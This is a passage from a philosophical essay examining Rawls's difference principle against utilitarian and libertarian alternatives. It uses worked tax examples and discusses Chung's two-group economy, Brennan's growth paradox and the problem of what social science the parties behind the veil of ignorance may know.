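Maximising average income alone would leave non-earners with nothing, which helps explain why Rawls took restricted utility, with its guaranteed minimum, more seriously as a rival. A floor of 25 needs less than half the tax that the difference principle requires. Raising the floor from 25 to 38 reduces average income from 84 to 58. People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about whether the higher floor is worth the lower average.

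Utilitarians who think that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they have will accept higher taxes than those who simply maximise income. Quiggin (2014), in *Rawls, Bentham and the Laffer curve (cross-post at Crooked Timber)*, writes that he had always understood the difference principle as requiring taxes at the top of the Laffer curve, the graph of revenue against the tax rate. He argues that if well-being rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar is worth only 1% as much to someone on $1 million a year as to someone on $10,000, so a transfer from the first to the second does good unless 99% of the money is lost. He cites a calculation by Diamond and Saez that extra income was worth 3.9% as much to the top 1% of Americans in 2007 as to the median family, which implies a top tax rate of 73%. A utilitarian who gives so little weight to the incomes of the very rich will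 tax them at close to the rate that raises the most revenue. The gap between 42% and 67% in the table is larger because a flat tax also falls on ordinary earners.

Quiggin found that Rawls was lukewarm about progressive income tax. Rawls thought that a society with limits on inheritance, open access to education and no unfair market power would not need it. Quiggin expects pre-tax incomes to be very unequal in any society realistic enough to need taxes. He seems right that Rawls's view of the tax has no logical connection with the difference principle, since Rawls could have changed his mind about the tax and kept the principle.

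The elasticity may depend on institutions. People who grew up in a society that admired contribution more than income might respond less to tax than people do now. If so, estimates from existing societies would understate the best tax rate for the society Rawls had in mind.

### Growth and Brennan's paradox

The tax example leaves out growth. Suppose one set of institutions provides a floor of 100 that rises by 1% a year, and another provides a floor of 80 that rises by 2% a year. The second floor overtakes the first in year 23, and after a century it is about 580, compared with about 270 for the first.

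People who are poor at the start need more than 23 years to come out ahead, because they must also make up the income they lost in the meantime. Their total income under the fast-growth institutions catches up with the alternative only after 42 years. A twenty-year-old who stayed poor throughout working life would end up about even, and a fifty-year-old would probably lose. Since Rawls measures people's prospects over a whole life, the difference principle gives different answers depending on whose lives count.

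In "Rawls' Paradox" (2007), Jason Brennan uses long-run growth to argue against Rawls. He says that a society that aims directly to do the most for its least advantaged may eventually leave them poorer than a society with other aims would. Yet Rawls requires society to pursue this aim openly and through particular kinds of institutions, even if that is a poor way to achieve it.

Faster growth alone would not create a paradox, because legislators who accepted the difference principle and took a long view could apply it by choosing the fast-growth institutions. Brennan's argument counts against the principle only if commitment to it slows growth, perhaps because voters who believe in it keep demanding a higher floor now. The parties would then have a reason to choose a different principle, since everyone will know the principle they choose. Whether a higher floor slows growth by anything like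 a percentage point a year is a contested empirical question.

A defender of Rawls can also deny that the difference principle requires the highest possible floor in the distant future. It seems unfair to ask today's poor to accept inequalities that do not benefit them for the sake of later poor people who will be better off than they are anyway. Rawls had a separate rule for relations between generations, the just savings principle, under which each generation saves as much as it would want earlier generations to have saved. He thought justice allows a society to stop accumulating capital once it can maintain just institutions, and he refers approvingly to John Stuart Mill's idea of a stationary economy. On this view, the slow-growth institutions could be just even though the floor ends up far higher under the fast-growth ones.

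This reply depends on the parties choosing that savings principle, and it is hard to see how maximin could lead them to it. The first generation is probably the poorest, so a rule that gave absolute priority to the poorest generation would forbid the first generation to save for its richer successors. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, defends Rawls's later explanation of the choice but finds that it works only if the parties use maximax, the rule of picking the option with the best possible outcome. He then argues that parties with more savings principles to choose from would select one that requires continual growth, which Rawls would have rejected. If Picchio is right, the just savings principle does not answer Brennan's objection, because the parties would want the growth that Rawls considered optional.

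### Chung's two-group economy

In 2023 Hun Chung tried to settle the choice between utilitarianism and Rawls's principles without arguing about risk. He used what he called the principle of dominance: if one option is better than another however things turn out, a rational chooser takes it whatever the probabilities. He built a model economy in which the parties, using only their knowledge of economics, would find that utilitarianism can be better for everybody.

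The economy has a richer and a poorer group. Each person has *T* hours to divide between work and leisure, and well-being is the square root of income plus hours of leisure. The poorer group earns 1 an hour and the richer group earns β, which is greater than 1. The government taxes only the richer group, at a rate *t*, and gives the revenue to the poorer group. Each group works the number of hours that maximises its own well-being:

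- richer group: β(1 − *t*)/4
- poorer group: (1 − β²*t*(1 − *t*))/4

With these hours, the poorer group's income is 1/4 at every tax rate. Its members want to work only until they have that much, because beyond that point they value an hour of leisure more than an hour's pay. Each unit they receive from the government replaces one they would have earned, so redistribution in this economy gives them more free time but no more income.

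A utilitarian government maximises total well-being, while Chung's Rawlsian government maximises the income of whichever group has less. The poorer group's income is 1/4 whatever the rate, so every rate up to (β − 1)/β does equally well. Above that, the richer group would have the lower income. Chung assumed that the government would choose the highest of these equally good rates to give the poorer group as much leisure as possible. This rate is exactly twice the utilitarian one.

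| Government | Tax rate | Poorer group's well-being | Richer group's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (β − 1)/2β | (β² + 3)/16 + *T* | (β + 1)/8 + *T* |
| Rawlsian | (β − 1)/β | β/4 + *T* | 1/4 + *T* |

The richer group always does better under the utilitarian government, and when β exceeds 3 the poorer group does too. With β = 4, the Rawlsian government taxes at 75% and collects 0.75 for the poorer group, while the utilitarian government taxes at 37.5% and collects 0.94 because the richer group works two and a half times as long. Chung concluded that nobody in such an economy would sacrifice anything for the general good, so Rawls's objections about sacrifice and stability would no longer apply.

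Chung cited United Nations figures on the ratio of the richest fifth's income to the poorest fifth's as evidence that real societies have a β above 3. The ratio was 9.4 in the United States in 2010–2017, and the lowest among about 150 countries was 3.5, in Ukraine. But these are ratios of income, whereas β is a ratio of hourly pay. In the model without tax, the richer group works β times as long and so earns β² times as much. A ratio of 9.4 then implies a β of about 3.1, and a ratio of 3.5 implies only about 1.9, though allowing for redistribution would raise both figures.

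Chung anticipated the reply that a Rawlsian government could adopt the lower tax rate. He answered that principles of justice must be public, so a society that openly set its taxes to maximise total welfare would be utilitarian, however well its poor did. Rawls had used the same kind of argument against utilitarians. The argument doesn't help Chung much, because the utilitarian rate lies within the range that his version of the difference principle permits, and a government could openly choose it for Rawlsian reasons.

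Shibata and Wiens (2025), in *Utilitarianism does not dominate*, identify two flaws in Chung's analysis. One is that the Rawlsian government chooses an inefficient tax rate when it could do otherwise. When β exceeds 2, the permitted range includes rates above 50%. Chung acknowledges in his notes that raising the rate beyond 50% makes everybody worse off, but his Rawlsian government does it anyway. With β = 4, a rate of 50% would give the poorer group 1.25 + *T* by Chung's formulas, more than the 1.19 + *T* it gets from the utilitarian government.

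The other flaw is that the poorer group's hours become negative, although Chung assumed that nobody can work less than zero hours. With β = 4, the formula gives about −0.69 under the utilitarian government and −0.5 under the Rawlsian one. The poorer group wants an income of only 1/4 but receives much more. The formula converts the surplus into leisure beyond the *T* hours that anyone has.

To correct this, suppose that the poorer group stops working when its transfer exceeds 1/4 and lives on the whole transfer, β²*t*(1 − *t*)/4. For β = 4 the results are:

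| Calculation | Government | Tax rate | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung's | Utilitarian | 37.5% | 1.19 + *T* | 0.63 + *T* |
| Chung's | Rawlsian | 75% | 1.00 + *T* | 0.25 + *T* |
| Corrected | Utilitarian | 28% | 0.89 + *T* | 0.72 + *T* |
| Corrected | Rawlsian | 50% | 1.00 + *T* | 0.50 + *T* |

The poorer group now does better under the Rawlsian government and the richer group under the utilitarian one. This is the ordinary conflict between D and B, and a larger wage gap does not change it. For any β above about 2.24, the corrected utilitarian rate stays at 28% and leaves the poorer group with roughly a tenth less well-being, apart from *T*, than the Rawlsian rate of 50% does. Shibata and Wiens likewise find that Chung's main result fails once hours cannot be negative.

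In the corrected model, both groups have the same income at the Rawlsian rate, but the "poorer" group has much higher well-being because it does no work. If the government maximised the well-being of whichever group had less of it, it would tax at only 20% when β = 4, which is below the utilitarian rate, and both groups would have a well-being of 0.80 + *T*. Whether the difference principle calls for more or less redistribution than utilitarianism can therefore depend on whether leisure counts as an advantage, which economics cannot settle.

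### Newhouse's unknown society

*In Defense of Liberal Equality* (Newhouse 2017) keeps Rawls's caution about risk but describes the parties' uncertainty differently. Newhouse reads Rawls as imagining a society with a fixed distribution of talents and a chooser who might have any of them. In her "Unknown Society Model", the chooser, Xenia, has definite talents but does not know what they are, and the talents of the people around her vary. Xenia has to choose between the difference principle and what Rawls called liberal equality, which keeps the basic liberties and fair opportunity but lets the market settle incomes.

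Newhouse considers three societies. In Spartanville everyone else is less talented than Xenia, in Equalitania everyone's talents have the same market value, and in Talentopia everyone else is more talented. If *a* is what Xenia would earn in the market, her income is:

| | Talentopia | Equalitania | Spartanville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal equality | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| Difference principle | *a* + a transfer | *a* | *a* − a tax |

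Xenia's worst outcome is to live in Spartanville under the difference principle, so under maximin she chooses liberal equality. Newhouse also allows that talented neighbours may raise Xenia's own income. Economists' estimates of this effect range from negligible to large, but her choice stays the same because the worst case is still Spartanville with no such effect. Newhouse expects Xenia to add a social safety net to the basic liberties, since great inequality could damage the self-respect of the poor. That brings her proposal close to restricted utility.

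The result depends on treating *a* as a single number. Xenia does not know her talents, so she also has to consider that *a* might be very low. In any given society, the person with the lowest income does at least as well under the difference principle as under the market. A cautious chooser who might be anyone in any society therefore has no reason to fear the difference principle more than the market. Newhouse's model changes the principle chosen by changing what the chooser takes for granted about herself, and it leaves the economics much the same.

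### Principle or policy

A rule that always picks what is best for the least advantaged can't do worse by them than another rule choosing from the same options, provided both use the same measure and period. Different elasticities and transfer costs therefore change the tax rate that the difference principle recommends, but they don't show that another principle would serve the least advantaged better. An economic argument against the principle itself has to show more. Brennan's would succeed if publicly adopting the difference principle reduced the options available later. Chung's model gives the parties no reason to switch principles once the hours are correct, though it does show that they need to decide whether leisure counts.

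The size of the elasticity can also matter to the parties, because Rawls's maximin argument assumes that his principles secure a decent minimum. Suppose that a decent life costs 40 in the tax example. The difference principle can provide a floor of 53 if the elasticity is 0.25, but only 38 if it is 0.5, in which case the assumption would be false.

The elasticity also affects how much the choice between the difference principle and restricted utility matters. If the required minimum is 25 and the elasticity is 0.25, restricted utility calls for a tax of about 27% and the difference principle for 80%. With an elasticity of 1, the highest possible minimum is 25, so both call for a tax of 50%. Parties who believed that people respond strongly to taxes would therefore have little reason to argue over which principle to adopt, while parties who believed that people respond weakly would be choosing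 between two very different societies.

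## How can the parties know social science, and whose do they believe?

Economists estimate the elasticity of taxable income by observing how people in a particular country respond to a particular change in the law. Rawls does not let the parties know about particular countries or dates, yet he expects them to know economics. Critics have asked how the parties could know such findings without knowing when and where they live. They have also asked which findings the parties would believe, since economists disagree about figures such as this elasticity.

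### Evidence with dates on it

D. D. Raphael raised the problem about dates in a 1974 review of *A Theory of Justice*. The philosopher Terence Rajivan Edward reconstructs the argument in *Doing history in the original position*. To know a finding, rather than just believe it, people must grasp the evidence for it. In social science the evidence consists of observations made at a certain time, so anyone who knows the evidence knows that they live at or after that time, and knows something about what happened before. For instance, anyone who knows how Americans' declared incomes changed after the tax reform of 1986 knows that it is at least 1986. But Rawls hid the date from the parties so that no generation could choose rules in its own favour.

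Edward adds a version of the argument that relies only on the findings of social science. Suppose it is a law of social science that people discover that barter is inefficient only after inventing money, and within a year of doing so. Parties who know that barter is inefficient can then infer that their society already has money. Their society could still be at any point in the very long period since money was invented, but other laws of the same sort would narrow the range.

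One response to Raphael is to give the parties the conclusions of social science without the evidence. Rawls seems to have intended this, but Edward points out that the parties would then not know how well supported each finding is. Suppose that two sets of rules each fit nine out of ten accepted findings, but the finding against the first set has much less data behind it than the finding against the second. The parties would want to know that. Edward suggests giving each finding a rating for the strength of its support, with no further details. The ratings would help, although the parties would have to take them on trust, and the findings themselves would still contain clues.

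### The veil as a ban on premises

Edward's own solution starts from another complaint about the original position, that nobody can imagine lacking so much knowledge. He thinks Rawls only asks people to leave certain information out of their arguments, not to imagine how it feels to have forgotten their sex, class and aims in life, as a science-fiction novelist might. Someone using the original position writes out an argument for choosing a set of rules and checks that no premise mentions anything the veil hides. They then ask, as with any argument, whether the premises are acceptable and whether the conclusion follows. Anyone who objects must leave out the same information.

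People often argue like this without noticing. Edward's example is a boss who pays £10 an hour and works out that ten hours' work earns £100. The boss may know the worker's sex, class and talents, and may dislike the worker, but the calculation uses none of this.

The simple solution to the history problem is then to ban some inferences as well as some premises. The parties may say in an argument that barter is inefficient, but they may not draw any conclusion about the date, even a valid one. Judges do something similar when they give reasons for a verdict without relying on evidence they have ruled out.

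Rawls sometimes writes as if a party might turn out to be a child, but as Margarita Levin notes in *The Problem of Knowledge in the Original Position*, anyone who can follow the reasoning can work out that they are not a small child. If Rawls forbids even that inference, she says, the parties no longer look much like representatives of real people. This is a problem if the parties are imaginary people with strangely limited minds, but much less of one on Edward's reading, where the ban applies to what real people write down.

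Levin's other objection, that a trait still affects people who do not know they have it, is harder to answer. A gambler at a racetrack may not know how much he dislikes risk, but his dislike still affects every bet he makes. Under Rawls's rules nobody can give their own timidity as a reason, but a timid person may still think a risk is foolish when someone else thinks it is reasonable. Checking the premises of an argument would reveal this influence only if the conclusion followed strictly from them, and Rawls leaves a lot to judgement.

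A more general objection is that limiting the parties' information presupposes an implausible idea of the mind as separable from what it knows. Another is that Rawls failed to set a problem with only one solution. If so, this idea of the mind would be useless for moral reasoning as well as implausible.

These two complaints seem connected. If the premises settled the answer, as they do in the boss's calculation, it would not matter who did the reasoning. But the parties must judge things like how bad it would be to live on a guaranteed minimum income. Someone who has lived on one may judge this differently from someone who has not, and may be unable to state what they learned as a premise both would accept. The ban on premises usefully prevents people from openly favouring themselves, but it cannot make two people with different experience give the same weight to the same reasons. The difficulty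 is smaller for the basic liberties, because people from very different backgrounds can see what is bad about serfdom.

### A special science for the parties

Edward's other solution is for the theorist to prepare a special social science for the parties, from which even a perfect reasoner could not tell the date. He compares this to a model aeroplane kit that comes with its own glue. In a milder version, which he calls dimming, the parties do get evidence, but only evidence that was available a hundred years ago. They might learn that it is 1920 or later, but nothing more precise. Edward sees a side benefit. Researchers no longer rely much on some of the social science that Rawls used, and this is less obviously a fault if the theorist is using old science on purpose.

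The parties need social science partly to rule out principles that no society could keep to, but century-old science may be wrong about which those are. If current science showed that the parties' first choice was unworkable, people could reject it and treat the original position as one stage of an inquiry. Edward is more interested in closer cases, where the parties rank one set of rules first and another second, but today's evidence suggests that the second is slightly more likely to be stable. "No Reversers" keep the first choice because the parties made it under fair conditions and the new evidence is weak. "Reversers", whose position Edward quite likes, switch to the second because the parties' science was never the best guide to stability.

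The Reversers seem right about the evidence. The only reason for using old science was to hide the date, and that does not make the science more accurate. However, the people who decide whether to reverse know when they live, and probably whether they would gain from the change. Dimming therefore prevents bias in the original choice but allows it when people review that choice. Banning inferences avoids this problem because the parties can use the best current findings as long as they draw no conclusions about the date. The history problem then looks manageable, provided people can agree on what those findings are.

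### Controversial among whom?

If the parties literally know the laws of psychology and economics, they know more than anyone alive. Levin calls the requirement that they know these laws "impressive window dressing". She thinks it conflicts with Rawls's claim that people can enter the original position at any time, because people can pretend to know less than they do but not more. Nobody has a complete psychology, so nobody can say what the parties would choose if they had one. Such a psychology might even show that the strains of commitment to Rawls's own principles are too great.

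Rawls could say instead that the parties use the best theory available. Levin replies that people in the eighteenth century would then have brought different beliefs to the original position from people in the twentieth, and might have chosen different principles. Economic beliefs have changed enough for that. Around 1800 many economists thought that if the poor had more to live on, they would have more children until wages fell back to their old level. If so, there would be little point in trying to raise the incomes of the poorest.

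Rawls can accept some of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of the original position as a device "to help us work out what we now think". If that is its purpose, people should use what they now believe about society and expect to revise the result. But this reply does not resolve the disagreements among contemporaries that Levin also mentions, such as the one between behaviourists and Freudians about human personality.

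Rawls's rule about science became narrower over time. In *A Theory of Justice*, he says of the parties that "no general facts are closed to them" (quoted on Glenn Peoples's philosophy blog). In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asks how citizens with deeply different religious and philosophical beliefs could justify laws to one another. He concludes that citizens arguing about fundamental political questions should rely on generally accepted beliefs, common-sense reasoning, and "the methods and conclusions of science, when these are not controversial" (quoted in Klosko's *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*). The parties may use the same material. Rawls adds that this excludes elaborate economic theories, such as theories of general equilibrium (which model all of an economy's markets together), if economists dispute them.

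Klosko explains how the rule fits into the original position, where the parties make two agreements, one on principles of justice and a "companion agreement" on what counts as evidence when citizens apply them. Without the second, citizens could all accept the difference principle and still have no common way to tell whether a law satisfied it. But the parties need some knowledge to choose rules of evidence, and Rawls says the people who set up the thought experiment must decide what the parties know.

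His reason for the rule is that governments use force, so citizens should be able to see and accept the grounds for using it. The rule also continues a theme from his Dewey Lectures, *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980), where he said that political philosophy should make explicit the shared ideas already latent in common sense. Because the rule selects beliefs by whether citizens can share them, it excludes a true finding that many people dispute and could admit a false one that everybody accepts.

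Rawls also needs to say who has to agree on a finding before the parties can use it. Evolutionary biology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes among the sciences the parties know, is uncontroversial among biologists but not among Americans. If disagreement among citizens is enough to exclude a finding, the parties lose a good deal of established science, and people who dislike a finding can remove it by disputing it loudly enough. If only disagreement among experts counts, citizens have to agree on who the experts are. Klosko doubts that they would, since many people in a diverse society might prefer to settle questions by religious authority or sacred texts. He also says Rawls offers no evidence that citizens share the basic ideas from which Rawls's rules of argument are meant to follow.

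*Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* argues that liberals in Rawls's tradition have mostly neglected scientific reasons and assumed that such reasons are public. It defends a test of accessibility, which a reason passes, roughly, if everyone accepts the standards for assessing it. It rejects the stricter test of shareability, which requires roughly that everyone accept the reason itself, because that test excludes too much. Studies of how people respond to taxes could pass the accessibility test even if economists disagreed about the results. The test therefore makes more science available to the parties, but it does not determine which of two competing estimates they should use.

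### A dilemma about disputed facts

*Knowledge and Social Facts in the Original Position* (2019), published in the journal of the philosophy honour society Phi Sigma Tau, presents these worries as a dilemma. Rawls assumes that people can discover social facts without presupposing political values. The article argues that even if a value-neutral social science is possible, people's actual opinions about society depend on their political outlook. If the theorist gives the parties social facts, those facts may bring political bias behind the veil, and a theorist who is not a liberal may supply facts that support illiberal policies. If the theorist withholds them, the parties lack information they need to design a just and well-organised society.

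This danger applies to the liberties as well as to economics. Someone who believes that societies fall apart without a shared religion could present this as a general fact, which would give the parties a reason to reject freedom of conscience. Rawls's rule excludes the claim because it is controversial, but the same person would also dispute the opposite claim, that religious diversity is perfectly safe.

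The tax example provides a test in economics. People on the right are often more inclined than people on the left to believe that high taxes discourage so much work that even the poor lose from them. In the example, whether this is true depends on the elasticity. Suppose that some economists put the elasticity at 0.25 and others at 1, and that a decent life again costs 40.

If the theorist gives the parties the lower figure, they learn that the difference principle can secure a decent life. With the higher figure, they learn that it cannot, and the maximin argument loses a premise. The theorist's opinion about taxes therefore affects how strong the case for the difference principle looks, even though nobody behind the veil has favoured themselves.

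If the theorist leaves out the disputed figure, the parties know only that people respond to taxes to some degree. They can still reject strict equality, because they can see that taxing away all differences in income would leave very little to share. But they cannot tell whether the difference principle would provide a decent minimum, or how much it would differ in practice from restricted utility.

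The parties could also take a middle course that the dilemma leaves out. Economists who disagree about the exact figure may agree that it lies between 0.25 and 1, and the parties could use that range to infer that the best possible floor is between 25 and 53. If a decent life cost 20 instead of 40, the difference principle would secure it at either end of the range, and the dispute would not matter to that premise. With a cost of 40, the dispute matters a great deal. So a disputed fact creates a problem for the parties only when their choice changes within the agreed range. *Knowledge and Social Facts in the Original Position* says that its criticisms are not decisive but point to an unresolved tension in Rawls's theory, which seems about right.

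### Disagreement without self-interest

A veil might leave in place other sources of disagreement besides political bias. In *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance* (2014), Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues argue that the veil removes moral disagreement that comes from self-interest, but that disagreement from deeper sources persists and takes on a different structure.

Rawls's dispute with Harsanyi looks like an example of a disagreement that self-interest doesn't explain. Both wanted to know what people would choose if they could not favour themselves, and neither obviously stood to gain from his answer, but Rawls arrived at the difference principle and Harsanyi at average utility. Rawls's parties can't disagree in this way because he gives them the same information and has them reason alike. But if two careful people follow the rules and reach different conclusions, neither can settle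 the matter by saying that the parties would be unanimous, because each thinks the parties would all agree with them.

Muldoon and colleagues look to consensus models for a solution. In one simple model, everybody repeatedly replaces their view with a weighted average of all the views, giving more weight to people whose judgement they trust more. The paper concerns moral disagreement, but the arithmetic is the same for any quantity. Suppose Anna thinks the elasticity is 0.25 and Ben thinks it is 1. In each round, Anna gives her own view a weight of 0.8 and Ben's 0.2, while Ben gives his own 0.6 and Anna's 0.4.

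| Round | Anna's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Anna's starting view counts twice as much as Ben's in the end because Ben trusts her more than she trusts him. When both are trying to find out the truth, it can be sensible for them to move towards each other's views, since another person's opinion can be evidence. If they were bargaining over money, meeting somewhere in between would just be a compromise.

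The model guarantees agreement in this case, but not that 0.5 is correct. It also needs weights for how much to trust each person, which people normally base on expertise and past success. Rawls's veil hides both. The parties could count every view equally, but then a large group of badly informed people would have more influence than a small group who had studied the question. Consensus models may therefore be better suited to real people comparing the results of the thought experiment than to the parties.

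### Asking less of the parties

Rawls could reply that the parties need very little social science. They need to know that people respond to incentives to some extent, that those with power sometimes abuse it, and that people find oppression hard to bear. Few experts or citizens would dispute these claims, which together make a fairly strong case for the basic liberties and against strict equality of income.

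Undisputed facts about society are not enough to lead the parties to the difference principle. To prefer it to restricted utility, they have to believe something like Rawls's prediction that a welfare state without limits on inequality may produce a demoralised underclass. Many social scientists would dispute that prediction, so Rawls's own rule against relying on disputed facts excludes it. The same goes for his claim that fair treatment produces more loyalty than sympathy or national feeling could.

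Another reply is to leave disputed facts to the later stages of Rawls's four-stage sequence, when legislators know their own society's circumstances. This fits his reminder, quoted in *Economic thinking in Rawls's thought* (2011), that "our topic is the theory of justice and not economics, however elementary", though he goes on to ask how high the social minimum should be and how a just society should arrange taxation and property.

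The tax example shows what legislators gain by waiting. The table compares the floor if society fixes the tax rate before it knows the elasticity with the floor if it fixes only the principle and sets the rate later.

| Elasticity | Floor if the rate is fixed at 50% | Floor if the rate is fixed at 80% | Floor if legislators choose the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 42 | 53 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 36 | 38 |
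| 1 | 25 | 16 | 25 |

A fixed rate of 80% would cost the least advantaged more than a third of their income if the elasticity turned out to be 1. The difference principle can be applied at any elasticity because it gives legislators a goal and leaves them to look up the facts. For disputes about tax rates, postponing the factual question is a good answer to the dilemma.

Postponement works less well for disputes that bear on the choice of principle. The parties could agree to adopt the difference principle if unlimited inequality demoralises the worst off, and restricted utility if it does not. But citizens would then have to settle a hard question in social psychology before they knew which principle governed them. They would also know their own incomes by then, so rich and poor would have motives to believe different answers. Citizens would therefore lack the settled public standard that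 Rawls wanted.

Rawls's later work suggests a third reply, which is to stop expecting everyone to agree on a single conception of justice. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) says that reasonable people disagree partly because they weigh evidence and values differently. He calls the sources of such disagreement the burdens of judgment. He thinks that reasonable principles can calm conflicts between classes or ethnic groups, but that disagreements arising from the burdens of judgment will always exist and limit how far people can agree. He also came to think that the society he imagined in 1971, whose members all affirm the same liberal doctrine, was impossible. He presented his own theory as one of several reasonable political conceptions.

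On this view, people who disagree about the effects of inequality can reasonably support different principles. They could settle the matter by voting, within a constitution that protects everyone's basic rights. This view gives more weight to disagreement among experts than the other replies do, and it fits the fact that philosophers have argued over the original position for decades without reaching agreement.

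Rawls gives up a lot with this admission, however. In 1971 one party picked at random could speak for everybody, and the choice of the two principles was supposed to show that they were superior to utilitarianism. Klosko complains that once Rawls admits that people can interpret the shared ideas of a democratic culture differently, his theory becomes just one position that readers may accept or reject. That seems too harsh for the basic liberties, which any of the reasonable conceptions would have to protect, but it is fairer for the difference principle. Someone who accepts equal liberties, fair opportunity and a decent minimum, but expects the poor to do well enough without further limits on inequality, need not have reasoned badly behind the veil.

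## Would a different theory of society lead to different principles?

Some of Rawls's critics accept the veil of ignorance but object to the beliefs he allows the parties behind it. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* describes these beliefs as "selective general knowledge of economics and politics". If the choice of beliefs determines the principles, a libertarian or a Marxist should be able to follow Rawls's procedure, give the parties a different account of society, and arrive at different principles.

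### Lomasky's libertarian Rawls

Robert Nozick, Rawls's colleague at Harvard, published the best-known libertarian reply to him, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in 1974. Libertarians hold that people have strong rights to their property and earnings, and that the state should do little beyond protecting those rights. Lomasky (2005), in *Libertarianism at Twin Harvard*, argues that the two philosophers are closer than they seem. Lomasky imagines a Twin Earth with its own Harvard, Rawls and Nozick, where Twin Rawls becomes a libertarian and Twin Nozick, who like the real Nozick starts from the idea that people own themselves, defends sweeping redistribution.

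Twin Rawls keeps the veil of ignorance, the priority of liberty and the strains of commitment (the difficulty of keeping to principles after learning one's place in society). Brinkmann (2019), in lecture slides that share the essay's title, identifies two claims that Twin Rawls adds to the parties' general knowledge: that large, powerful states fall under the control of powerful sectional interests, and that free markets do the most for welfare.

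Parties who believe this have a reason to keep the state small, since whoever captures it will control the money and powers they grant it to help the poor. They also expect to lose little by relying on markets. Twin Rawls then widens the basic liberties. Barbara Fried's *The Unwritten Theory of Justice* (2011) quotes Lomasky's complaint that Rawls's list leaves out the freedom to make contracts, to employ people, and to accumulate and invest wealth. John Tomasi has also criticised this omission.

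Lastly, the parties doubt that the better off could keep to the difference principle. Rawls wants citizens to share one another's fate, but Lomasky replies that people normally accept such demanding ties only with family and friends. He asks whether anyone but saints and heroes could live by the principle. He also notes that Rawls rejected heavy redistribution between countries because it would tie them together too closely, and he sees no reason why the same worry should not apply to fellow citizens.

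The claim about captured states is empirical, and whether it is true can make a large difference to the poor. In the earlier tax example, with an elasticity of 0.5, the equal grant would be smaller if powerful groups diverted part of the revenue meant for it.

| Share of revenue diverted | Best tax rate for people who earn nothing | Their income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 38 |
| Half, whatever the tax rate | 67% | 19 |
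| A share equal to the tax rate (40% at a 40% tax) | 40% | 19 |

If the powerful take half of whatever the state collects, the poor get half as much, but the tax rate that is best for them stays the same. That rate falls if the powerful take a larger share as the budget grows, but only to 40%, which is still far more than a libertarian would allow. The parties would choose a rate close to zero only if they believed that hardly any of the money reaches the poor, or that growth and charity would provide for people who cannot earn.

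Rawls can also accept much of Twin Rawls's economics without changing his principles. Van Schoelandt (2021), in *Reflections on Alexander Rawls's Desert-Inclusive Justice*, points out that the difference principle doesn't tell governments to maximise transfers. Someone who thinks redistribution makes the poor poorer should therefore oppose it on Rawls's own grounds. Fried likewise says that if Adam Smith's followers were right that unregulated markets benefit everyone, the difference principle would commit Rawls to laissez-faire.

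That would be a libertarian policy, though, not a libertarian principle, which has to forbid taxing the rich to help the poor even when it works. The claim about capture supports such a principle only if legislators will nearly always abuse the authority to redistribute, so that the parties do better to withhold it. This might be true of some countries, but rich people can capture a small state too. Many social scientists would also dispute the claim as a general law, so Rawls's rule about uncontroversial science excludes it.

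The argument about the better off is harder to answer. Rawls worried mainly about whether the worst off could accept their position, and Nozick had already pointed out that the better off might complain too. Brinkmann asks whether the debate relies on armchair psychology, and why anyone describing an ideal society should assume that its people would have the motives people have now. Those who grew up under the difference principle might never think of the extra income as theirs. This is plausible, but Rawls has about as little evidence for it as Lomasky has for the opposite.

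### How little turns Rawls into Nozick?

Fried writes that a "small cottage industry" has grown up to show how little it takes, logically, to turn Rawls into Nozick or Nozick into Rawls. She is more doubtful. If the two disagreed only about facts, she says, changing somebody's factual beliefs would be enough to reconcile them. She asks what would happen if Rawls came to believe that people need strong property rights to pursue their projects in life, or if libertarians came to believe that people don't. She assumes that the disagreement would survive.

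She thinks Rawls ranks political liberties above economic ones because of his own idea of a good life. Lomasky objects that a theory meant to respect people's different aims should respect getting rich as much as taking part in politics. Fried suspects that libertarians' economic hunches follow their politics as closely as Rawls's follow his.

The moral disagreement is clearest over the veil. Most libertarians object to it because it hides people's talents and so makes everyone start as equals. Nozick said that Rawls could claim to respect the differences between persons only by insisting very strongly on the distinction between people and their abilities. No discovery about markets could show whether a talented person is entitled to know her talents when she bargains. Twin Rawls keeps the veil, so he has already given up the point on which libertarians most often reject Rawls. He must defend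 property rights to someone who may turn out to have no property and few marketable skills.

The policies can be much more alike than the principles. According to Fried, most prominent libertarians other than Nozick would guarantee a basic minimum to people who can't provide for themselves. Left-libertarians, who think that natural resources and sometimes even a society's accumulated knowledge belong to everyone, can justify taxing away nearly all income. Nozick's own theory requires people to put right past thefts, and Fried remarks that this could begin with giving America back to the Native Americans. Twin Nozick's reasoning is similar. Since nobody has complied perfectly with the rules for acquiring and transferring property, he cannot assume that people are entitled to what they now own.

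Rawls also changed his position, and came to treat the difference principle as one of several ways to give all citizens enough to make use of their liberties. Fried thinks that if Rawls had gone on to settle for a decent minimum, and had made people's shares depend more on their own choices, he and many libertarians might have been left "haggling over numbers". So a small change might bring their policies together, though neither man would accept the other's reasons without a change of moral view.

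Lomasky accuses Rawls of being more committed to his egalitarian conclusions than to the premises that are supposed to yield them. Someone using reflective equilibrium can favor their conclusions in this way to some extent, but they can't revise their beliefs about how states behave just because those beliefs lead to an unwelcome principle.

### Miller's ruling class

In "Rawls and Marxism" (1974), the philosopher Richard Miller kept the original position and asked what would happen if the parties accepted part of Marx's account of society. He needed three claims:

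- No social arrangement that the best-off class would accept is acceptable to the worst-off class.
- The best-off class is a ruling class, in the sense that the main political and ideological institutions serve its interests.
- Members of that class typically have a much more acute need for wealth and power than other people do.

Behind the veil, any party might turn out to belong to the ruling class, perhaps as an industrialist with an intense need for wealth and power. The parties cannot be confident that they could live with the difference principle, so they cannot agree to it in good faith. The first claim suggests that they couldn't agree on anything else either. Miller's argument therefore implies that people in a class society have no common ground on which to make a contract, rather than that they would choose a more egalitarian principle.

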